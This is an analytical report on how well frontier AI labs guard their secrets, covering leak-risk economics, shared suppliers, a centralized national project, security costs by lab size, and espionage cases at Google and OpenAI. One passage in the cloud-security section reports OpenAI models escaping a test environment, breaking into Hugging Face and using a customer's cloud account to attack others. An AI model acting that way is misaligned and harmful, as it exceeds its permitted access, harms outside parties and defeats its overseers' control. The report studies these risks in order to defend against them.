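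The weakest-link rule also affects how much labs want to spend on security. No lab gains much by guarding a shared secret far better than its least careful rival, so one lab's low standard can lower everyone's. But each lab also knows that its own failure could undo all the others' work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with people who contributed in turn. As theory predicted, people left the work to others least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

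Rival AI labs have a harder task than the people in those experiments, because they see little of each other's security, which makes it hard to match. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

Varian's legal remedy is a standard of due care. If the system fails, a participant pays for the others' losses only if it fell short of the standard. Making participants pay for any failure isn't enough under the weakest-link rule, because the right outcome needs effort from all of them at once. For AI, the equivalent would be a minimum level of security for every lab that holds comparable secrets, which would reduce the risk without merging labs. It would do less for secrets that only one lab knows, since a careless lab then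 endangers mainly itself.

### Shared suppliers, friends and former colleagues

All the calculations above assume that leaks are independent events. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, states this assumption explicitly for its own model. The assumption is doubtful in AI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading companies as a single, tightly connected ecosystem whose members use the same cloud providers and hire from the same small pool of researchers.

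Suppliers are the clearest example, because a breach at one supplier can put several competing labs at risk. The start-up Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In April 2026 it confirmed a breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many AI developers use. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and that the labs' training methods may have been exposed.

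Attackers compromised LiteLLM again that October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the project traced the attack to a key it had accidentally published in May and failed to revoke. Users downloaded the malicious version roughly 49,000 times in the two hours or so that it was available. Within hours, the attackers were testing which AI models on Amazon's cloud they could access with stolen passwords. The account shows how quickly one mistake can reach thousands of organizations, though it doesn't show that a frontier lab lost secrets.

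Having fewer labs reduces the chance of a leak by less if the labs share a supplier. Suppose that half of each lab's 10% annual risk comes from a supplier that serves them all. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 45% with ten labs and 19% with three, compared with 65% and 27% if leaks are independent. There is also a 5% chance each year that every lab leaks through the supplier, however many labs there are. If leaks were independent, the chance that all ten labs leaked in the same year would be one in ten billion.

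Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated attacks through software suppliers feasible even for amateurs. For the highest level of protection, they recommend that a lab buy equipment and services for different compartments through separate channels, so that a state with leverage over one supplier can't reach every compartment. Using separate suppliers for separate labs would help for the same reason, though the labs would lose some of the savings that large suppliers offer.

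Social ties can connect labs in a similar way. An invitation on the events site Luma, *engineering serendipity*, offered places to 30 AI researchers in San Francisco and listed DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the employers of earlier guests. Another, *Top AI Researchers Roundtable & BBQ Party at a $50M Mansion*, advertised "cross-organization insight exchange" and a trusted setting for sensitive ideas. Such gatherings would suit a spy who wanted contacts at several labs, as would a house shared by researchers from different companies. The invitations don't show that any guest revealed a secret.

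Researchers may also leak information unintentionally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that AI research has a culture of open discussion, and that people may not know which technical details their employer considers secret. Researchers who change jobs still remember the habits they learned at their old lab, even after an exit interview, and may not recognise that some of these are proprietary techniques.

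Job moves also increase the number of people who know a secret. In Grimes's model, the number of conspirators stays the same or shrinks as members die or leave, but a researcher who leaves a lab still knows its methods, and the replacement has to learn them. If 600 people know a secret and 90 of them leave and are replaced each year, 870 people will know it after three years. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the yearly risk rises from 6% to 8%. The increase is much larger if one of the researchers who left teaches the method to 600 new colleagues at another lab.

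Even the most senior people often make such moves. In the summer of 2026, Google lost the researcher Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, according to Axios. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, and was reportedly returning to OpenAI. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple has sued the company, alleging that it used internal Apple codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. No court has yet established whether this happened, and hiring people for their general skill is lawful and normal.

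A leak to an American competitor does less harm to national security than a leak to a foreign state, but it gives the foreign state another company it could steal the information from. Merging labs would stop some of these leaks between companies. It could also encourage ambitious researchers to leave and start their own labs, which would have few security staff at first to protect the ideas brought from the old employer, including some of its best.

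### One guarded national project

Some people want to concentrate the most advanced American AI work in a single government-led project. The usual model is Los Alamos, the secret town in New Mexico where the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) examines what such a project would need to protect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks.

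The security case for a single government project is that a government can take precautions that a company can't easily take, such as keeping the weights in buildings with armed guards and no connection to outside networks, checking the hardware for hidden flaws, and investigating staff before and after hiring them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that concentration in general leaves fewer systems to defend and more money to defend each one. By the first formula, a single project is safer than three labs with a 10% yearly risk each if its own yearly risk is below 27%.

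That comparison covers only whether a leak happens. A leak from the single project could expose nearly everything, and every rival would know to target that project. Forethought's researchers expect the project to provoke more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones, before its defences were ready. They also note that parts of the attack surface grow with the number of people and buildings, so a project much larger than the labs it replaced could be harder to defend than all of them together.

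The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't need to know how the bomb worked. Even so, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos. Strictly limiting who knows a secret reduces the number of people who can leak it, but the scientists who need to know it still can.

Staffing a guarded project would be harder today. A standard government background check can take months or years, and AI Frontiers doubts that investigators could complete one for many of the best candidates, because by some measures nearly half of top-tier researchers worldwide come from China. The share at American institutions is lower, but it would still be a large group to exclude. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a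 start-up instead. They would take what they knew with them, and less guarded companies would then employ some of the project's best potential staff.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on weights, thinks the burden is smaller than this suggests. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work in a lab doesn't require direct access to the full weights of the best model, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. This argument works well for weights but less well for algorithmic insights. Nevo also warned that there is no reliable way to ensure that attackers can't extract secrets from an AI system connected to the internet, so even a well-guarded project would lose some protection once the public could use its models.

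Forethought's researchers were unsure whether a single project would make theft of the weights less likely overall. They thought it more likely to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources for a difficult operation and would have a stronger motive to try. They tentatively oppose centralization, but mainly because of the danger of concentrating so much power, not because of security. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no side on whether to build one, but warns that a careless or insecure project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does. She proposes that the project include a division to prepare for the theft of its weights.

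Much of the protection is possible without a merger. As Forethought notes, the government could provide strong security to several companies or require it of them, and cheaper security technology would make that easier. Each company would then have less worth stealing than a national project would, and a spy who got into one wouldn't have access to all of them, provided they didn't share suppliers.

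## Are large labs better protected than small ones?

A large lab can usually afford better defences against hackers, because much of the cost of security doesn't depend on how many people the lab employs, but it also has more to defend. The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is too limited to show which effect is stronger. No public study directly compares established labs with spinout labs, which are new companies started by researchers who left a larger lab.

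### The cost per employee

If a good security programme cost $50 million a year, a lab with 5,000 employees would spend $10,000 per employee on it, while a lab with 50 would spend $1 million per employee.

Some security costs are fixed. To watch a network around the clock, a lab has to fill 168 hours of shifts a week, which takes about five people even if only one is on duty at a time. Those five would be a tenth of the staff at a hypothetical 50-person lab and a thousandth of the staff at a 5,000-person one. Other costs, such as laptops and background checks, grow with the workforce. A bigger network also produces more alerts to investigate, so the larger lab would need more than five people on watch, but not 500.

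Even the largest labs are too small to reach the top of RAND's security scale on their own, because fixed costs are highest there. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that full-scale data centres able to resist the most capable states would cost tens of billions of dollars, and says it is unlikely that anyone will build one without government support.

Headcount can be a misleading guide to what a lab can afford. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had about 20 employees in mid-2025, according to Technology Magazine (2025). Calcalist's *Safe Superintelligence is valued at $32B and doesn't want you to know* reported that it had also raised $2 billion in new funding. The imaginary programme would cost SSI $2.5 million per employee each year, but only 2.5% of that funding. A spinout that had raised $100 million would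 spend half of it on the programme in the first year.

### How much protection is worth buying

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) introduced what became the standard model of how much a firm should spend on protecting information. The model starts by multiplying three numbers to get the expected loss: the loss from a breach (λ), the probability of an attack (t), and the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra (v). If a breach would cost a lab $1 billion, the chance of an attack is 40%, and half of attacks would succeed, the expected loss is $200 million.

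Extra spending, z, makes an attack less likely to succeed, but each dollar helps less than the one before. The firm should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that an attack succeeds is

v ÷ (αz + 1)

where α measures how effective the spending is. Suppose the first $50 million halves the probability. A total of $100 million then cuts it to a third, and $150 million to a quarter. The table shows the best choice for labs with different amounts at stake.

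| Expected loss with no extra spending | Best extra spending | Expected loss that remains | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $0 | $40 million | $0 |
| $100 million | $21 million | $71 million | $9 million |
| $200 million | $50 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| $800 million | $150 million | $200 million | $450 million |

The lab in the first row spends nothing because even its first dollar would prevent only 80 cents of expected loss. None of the others spends more than a quarter of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of curves, including this one, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. Mathematicians later extended the result to many other curves, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*.

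The table also shows when merging labs could save money. Four separate labs that each expect to lose $200 million would together spend $200 million on protection and still expect to lose $400 million. If they merged, and attacks became no more likely, the new lab would spend $150 million and expect to lose $200 million. But this assumes that $50 million halves the risk at the merged lab too. If halving the risk costs four times as much at a lab four times the size, merging saves nothing. The argument for large labs therefore depends on how quickly the cost of protection grows with size, which Gordon and Loeb didn't study. One of the cases they say they left out is using a single investment to protect several sets of information.

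They also assume that the firm already has basic security, so that new spending brings no new fixed costs. This assumption fits an established lab better than a spinout. Suppose a serious programme needs another $30 million for staff and equipment before it has any effect. The lab with an expected loss of $200 million would still go ahead, and its total spending of $80 million would be 40% of the expected loss, above the 37% ceiling. The lab with an expected loss of $100 million would do nothing, because it would be paying $30 million to save $9 million. A small lab may therefore have weak security because a full programme isn't worth the money, even if its managers are careful.

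The security spending that is best for a lab may be far too little for everyone else. Gordon and Loeb's model counts only the firm's own losses, and they say it isn't intended for national assets or catastrophic losses. Nevo points out that a company's peacetime profits wouldn't suffer if a foreign state planted a hidden weakness in its AI model for use in a war. Suppose a lab's own expected loss is $200 million and other people's is $600 million. The lab would choose to spend $50 million, although $150 million would be best for everyone together. Nevo adds that competition discourages a lab from spending heavily on security unless its rivals do the same.

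When a spinout estimates what it could lose from a leak, it also leaves out the harm to its founders' former employer. The founders may remember unpublished methods from their old lab, and if those methods leak, much of the damage falls on that lab.

### What a small team does better

Every employee, contractor, office and old computer system gives an attacker another possible way in. According to Nevo, a leading lab's code can run to billions of lines, which is too much to check by hand. In a team of 20, everyone knows everyone, so a stranger asking questions stands out and colleagues may notice when someone is in trouble. A small team also has fewer people who could leak a secret, though a large lab can match that by limiting how many people have access to it.

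A small lab has more trouble using a large lab's security methods. It can't divide a secret among isolated teams if it has only one team. If the person who runs the servers also approves access requests, nobody checks that person's work. Each researcher probably also knows a larger share of the lab's secrets, which makes each a better target.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the rare spinout whose security habits have attracted press coverage. According to Calcalist, its employees don't name the company on LinkedIn and its Tel Aviv office has no sign. Technology Magazine adds that SSI reportedly has job candidates leave their phones in Faraday cages, which block radio signals. These precautions cost very little and make it harder for a spy to work out whom to approach. But many of the staff work from home, so SSI loses one of a small team's main advantages, being able to keep all its work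 in one guarded place. SSI says that its business model insulates security from short-term commercial pressures. That is plausible for a company with no product to ship, but outsiders can't judge from it how well SSI guards its servers.

A spinout is probably most vulnerable at the beginning, when its founders already know a lot about training a frontier model but may not have hired anyone to protect that knowledge. This weakness does not have to last. Anthropic, which began in 2021 as a spinout from OpenAI, now has one of the industry's more detailed sets of published security commitments. There is no public record of how long spinouts usually take to build a security team, or of what they lose in the meantime.

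### What the scorecards measure

Outsiders have graded AI companies mainly on what the companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on evidence that was public by the end of 2024. The average score for protecting model weights was 22.9%, the lowest for any commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 66.7% each, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme against insider threats.

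These results don't follow company size. Anthropic scored higher on weights than Google, which is many times larger, and Apple came last overall with 13.3%, although it had signed the commitments about a year after the others. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, averaged 74.4% across all commitments, against 40.7% for the other ten. Working at the frontier seems to matter more than size. But a company that kept its excellent security secret would have scored zero for weights, and the study acknowledges that publishing every precaution could help attackers.

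The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent but less useful here, because it has no separate grade for information security. It ranked Anthropic first of nine companies and the French company Mistral last. Four of the nine have published no safety framework of their own, including Alibaba Cloud, part of one of China's largest technology groups, and the much smaller DeepSeek and Mistral. The index doesn't cover SSI or any other very young spinout. Evidence about such labs may stay scarce, since the American state laws it quotes require "large" frontier developers to publish their frameworks.

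Published promises are also hard to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0% for measurable limits on access to its models. The company had promised to make theft of its model weights "extremely difficult", but gave no figure that an outsider could check.

Two people who study lab security have estimated how well frontier labs are protected, but neither separates large labs from small ones. Thiergart (2025), a leader of an industry group working towards RAND's top level of protection, judged in the talk *Security* that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 or approaching level 3, while some were much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, put the frontier companies at roughly level 3, which should stop criminal groups and insiders but not states. Labs also don't publish comparable figures for security staff, and reports of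 individual hires, such as OpenAI's from the CIA, don't show each lab's ratio of security specialists to researchers.

A fair comparison would need inspectors who can see what labs keep private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors check companies' security claims against non-public information. If the auditors examined young labs too and used the same tests for every lab, they could answer much of the question.

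### Breaches at small and large firms

Both large and small labs have had breaches. Wiz's *Exposure Report* describes a search of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for passwords and access keys belonging to 50 leading private AI companies. Wiz, which sells security products, found working ones from 65% of the companies it could scan. Among the companies with leaks, the one with the smallest GitHub presence had 14 staff accounts and no public code. Another company, with 28 accounts and 60 public collections of code, had no leaks, which Wiz attributes to good password management. Size didn't decide the outcome in those two cases, but Wiz hasn't published separate leak rates for larger and smaller companies.

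When Wiz tried to warn the companies, almost half of its warnings either failed to arrive or got no reply. Many of the companies had no official channel for such reports. A small firm could catch up on this at little cost by publishing a contact address and having someone read the messages.

In May 2026, one hacking campaign reached both Mistral, a small lab, and OpenAI, a large one. A group called TeamPCP stole about 450 code repositories from Mistral and threatened to leak them unless someone bought them, according to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral confirmed a breach but said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. The campaign also compromised two OpenAI employees' computers, according to the news-summary site PixelMind AI, and OpenAI replaced the certificates that prove its apps are genuine. Mistral's known losses look worse, which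 fits the idea that larger labs contain damage better. But this is only one pair of companies, and the attackers may have happened to compromise a more useful machine at Mistral.

Large labs also make elementary mistakes. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists three at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. A badly configured publishing system revealed information about the unreleased Mythos Preview model, the company accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code, and unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that those users had drawn on information from the breach at Mercor, the three-year-old supplier of training data. They could use the model, but there is no report that they obtained its weights. Anthropic's security in this case depended partly on that of a much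 younger firm. A large budget does not stop insiders either. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential files.

Breach counts can't establish whether large or small labs are safer, because companies choose which breaches to disclose. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their technology. The company told its staff and board in April but not the public, who learned of it the following year, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. A small lab may never learn of a breach if no one monitors its network.

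### Renting security from a cloud provider

A small lab can avoid many fixed costs by renting computers from a cloud company. The provider guards the buildings, maintains the machines and fixes weaknesses in the basic software, and it spreads the cost over thousands of customers. SSI trains on Google's AI chips, and Technology Magazine called it the most important outside customer for those chips. With about 20 people, SSI can therefore keep its models in data centres far better protected than any it could build. But it has to trust Google, which owns a competing frontier lab.

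The customer still has to decide who gets access and set up its own software safely. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). The models also used a customer's account at Modal, a cloud provider, to launch attacks. Modal's chief technology officer told reporters that the customer had set up a page where anyone on the internet could run code, and that nobody had breached Modal's own platform (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

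Leaked credentials cause the same problem. Wiz found that one company, which it doesn't name, had leaked a key to about 1,000 private models stored at Hugging Face. A thief with that key would have looked like an ordinary user, however well Hugging Face protected its servers.

Labs of every size also lack some things that no cloud company sells. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers don't have governments' classified intelligence about attackers. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, proposes that agencies share more of it and that the industry set up a centre to exchange warnings. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun writing a common standard for data centres at RAND's top security level. Shared warnings and designs would spare a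 50-person lab from paying for research that every lab needs, though the lab would still have to employ someone with the time and authority to act on them.

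## What do the known cases of theft and spying show?

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company took place at Google, where an engineer named Linwei Ding copied thousands of pages about the company's AI supercomputers while looking for a second career in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on 14 counts, seven of them for economic espionage, but a judge threw out those seven in August. The other public cases are harder to learn from because one defendant is awaiting trial, another faces a civil suit from his former employer, and nobody has publicly identified the hacker who got into an OpenAI staff forum in 2023.

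### Theft and espionage in American law

American law treats stealing a company's secrets and stealing them for a foreign state as different crimes. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. To prove trade secret theft under section 1832 of the federal criminal code, prosecutors must show that the thief intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically. For economic espionage, under section 1831, they must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine per count, compared with 10 years and $250,000 for trade secret theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

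The espionage charge covers more than working for an intelligence service. In 2025 Ding asked the court to dismiss it because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft and he had never disclosed the secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments, as Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* reported. Chhabria read the law as requiring only that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and the benefit can be reputational, strategic or tactical. But he thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese state, since Ding might simply have wanted to profit from an opportunity it offered.

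The same stolen file can therefore lead to either charge, depending on what the thief intended at the time. An engineer who copies a chip design to start a company has committed theft, while one who expects a state laboratory to use it may also have committed espionage. The owner's loss and the foreign state's eventual gain could be just as large in both cases.

### What Ding took from Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on clustering, the technology that connects thousands of chips to train one large model. According to The Wire China, whose account draws on the trial evidence, the job gave him authorized access to internal documents on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and on its systems of Nvidia chips. His lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty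 of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

A recruiter had been putting Ding in touch with Chinese companies, with little success. One company said that Google built most of its systems itself, so its employees might not adapt well elsewhere. In May 2022 Ding had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that soon offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,000 a month. Also in May, he began uploading work notes, full of text and screenshots from Google's internal website, to a personal account. By spring 2023 he had uploaded 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

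The secrets Ding took covered the design of Google's AI chips and network cards, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that organises thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The department's list includes no model weights. A thief would need a great many chips to use this knowledge, because it concerns how to build the machines on which labs train and run their models.

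In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell the software team about one of Google's internal resources, and asked whether there were any confidentiality requirements. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. Trade-secret law can also protect information that someone has memorised, but that protection is harder to enforce in practice. Investigators could count the files Ding had uploaded, whereas a talk to Rongshu's engineers might have left no record.

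Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and later set up his own company, Zhisuan, which joined the Chinese start-up incubator MiraclePlus. He was still working for Google that November when he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. In his slides, he claimed that fewer than ten people in the world could build computing platforms with tens of thousands of chips, and that he was one of them. He was a mid-level engineer, so this was probably an exaggeration. But investors who believed his skills were that scarce had a reason to pay more for what he knew.

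### How Google found out

Google's monitoring caught only a small part of the copying. In early December 2023, its security team noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, some with information about employees, and suspected he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video call. Ding, who was in China, denied having another job and signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator closed the case without knowing about the 14,000 pages.

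Google also missed a sign that Ding was in China. His laptop was connecting from there while an intern swiped his badge at the office from time to time, as he had asked her to. The intern testified that he hadn't told her he was going to China to raise money. A member of the security team told the court that Ding's method of copying had removed the contextual information that the monitoring software used to flag files. The volume of activity probably also made the copying harder to notice, since Google's software records about six million uploads and downloads a day.

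At the end of December, someone outside Google told the company about the presentation in Beijing. Google's security staff suspended Ding's access to the internal network about an hour later, then found the uploads in his laptop's activity logs. Google referred the case to the FBI on January 5, 2024, and agents searched his home the next day, one day before his one-way flight to Beijing. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but the trial evidence shows that the company depended on the tip.

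Nicholas Eftimiades, a former American defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding had behaved more blatantly than the people in other cases. A more discreet engineer with the same files could have left the country before anyone checked the logs.

### Why the espionage verdicts fell

Ding's lawyers admitted that he had taken notes and started a business in China, but denied that the notes were trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), they argued that Google had already described much of the technology in public patents and that the notes were like one piece of a complex puzzle. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even part of Google's system from the 105 documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone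 or opened them after uploading them, but argued that he could have used them to skip large parts of the design process.

On January 29, 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each category of secrets. Judge Chhabria upheld the theft verdicts in June. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his finding of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files.

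The espionage verdicts depended on what Ding intended when he uploaded the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. Most of the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from later in 2023. In November he discussed investment with a state-owned company, and around December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and said he would help China develop world-class computing infrastructure. Prosecutors argued that he had planned such partnerships from the start. Chhabria replied that it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October.

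Ding had also downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023. By then, he was looking for state customers. Prosecutors might have built an espionage case on that download, but Chhabria said they hadn't argued at trial that it was a separate theft. Ding's lawyer objected that prosecutors couldn't change their case after the verdict.

On August 20 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. The judge found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that he intended to give it any secrets. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the evidence suggested only that in late 2023 he had developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government". The judge called the theft itself "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal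 After IP Theft Trial*.

In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026), the lawyers Adams and Brown concluded that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that they intended to help a foreign government. That makes the economic espionage charge poorly suited to amateurs, who may steal first and look for customers later. If Ding had reached Beijing and built a supercomputer for a state-owned company, China's government could have gained from Google's work even if he had never thought about the government while copying it.

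When the jury convicted Ding, an FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. That conviction no longer stands. What remains of the case resembles how the US Department of Justice described it when it first charged him in 2024, accusing him of working to enrich himself and two Chinese companies.

### The sentence and the sanctions

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Each of the seven remaining counts carried a maximum of ten years. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding was appealing his conviction. An appeals court could also restore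 the espionage verdicts if prosecutors persuaded it that the jury had enough evidence for them, though The Next Web calls the standard for such an appeal demanding.

The government has also used sanctions, which don't require a jury. On October 19 the State Department sanctioned five entities: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company, and three related investment entities. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them all. The sanctions law covers foreigners who engage in significant theft of American trade secrets or benefit from it, so officials don't have to show that the theft helped a government. Americans may not buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds. The article still describes Ding as convicted of espionage, two months after his acquittal.

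Although a company can benefit from a theft it didn't plan, the inclusion of MiraclePlus is surprising because prosecutors alleged at trial that Ding had deceived the incubator as well as Google. They said he had given it a senior Google executive as a reference, with an email address that Ding himself controlled.

### A recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, of planting a recording device at the company. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence. His LinkedIn profile lists an earlier job at Meta, according to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026).

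The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint against the arrested man, Alfozan. On about September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded it had been there for about two days. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to enter it or take part in meetings there. People often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and OpenAI's dealings with governments.

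Prosecutors charged Alfozan only with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. To convict him, they don't have to prove that he took a trade secret or worked for a foreign state. When officials announced the arrest, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, promised to protect American intellectual property from "foreign threats", which the charge doesn't mention.

In the argument over bail, prosecutors cited Alfozan's frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also alleged that a Saudi military official had bought the business-class tickets Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave the country in October, as CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reported. Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail that month as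 a flight risk.

Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. They said these included dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and that many involved what may be trade secrets. In a motion for release, his lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, and none to support "speculation" that he was an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors objected that the defence was treating their investigation as complete.

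On November 24 Tse ruled that Alfozan could leave jail on a $1 million bond, wearing an ankle monitor, according to a CNBC report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Alfozan is to pay $500,000 of the bond and three long-standing friends guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* adds that the judge cited insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. A bail hearing is about whether the defendant will return to court, so his guilt or innocence is still to be decided at trial. Jury selection is due to begin on January 20.

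The two sides' statements about the evidence could both be true. A recording may contain a company's secrets without showing why someone made it or who was going to hear it. As in Ding's case, it may turn out to be easier to prove what a person took than whom they took it for.

If the allegations are true, a microphone in the room bypassed any protections on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's staff found this device after about two days, but recordings from throughout September would mean someone had been listening for weeks.

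### The 2023 forum hack and the suit against Xuechen Li

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal staff forum. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker took details from discussions there but didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives hadn't told the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and saw no threat to national security. After the breach, Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other states from stealing its secrets.

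The hacker has not been publicly identified, so outsiders can't check whether the executives were right. They also can't tell how useful the stolen details were. Forum posts from early 2023 have probably lost most of their technical value by now, but a rival reading them that spring might have learned which research directions OpenAI thought promising.

Xuechen Li's case involves a move between two American labs. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Li, a former engineer on its Grok models, in federal court in California. xAI alleged that Li sold about $7 million of its stock and accepted a job at OpenAI, then copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system shortly before resigning. According to xAI, its security staff discovered the copying after he left, and he admitted it in a meeting. In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on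 generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order limits possible harm until the court can hear the evidence, and doesn't establish that xAI's account is true.

xAI also sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had hired away employees to get at xAI's secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026, while allowing xAI to revise it. The judge found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged anyone to steal secrets, or that former xAI employees used stolen secrets once they worked there. An engineer may take files to a new job without the new employer asking for them or even knowing about them.

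### Who stood to gain

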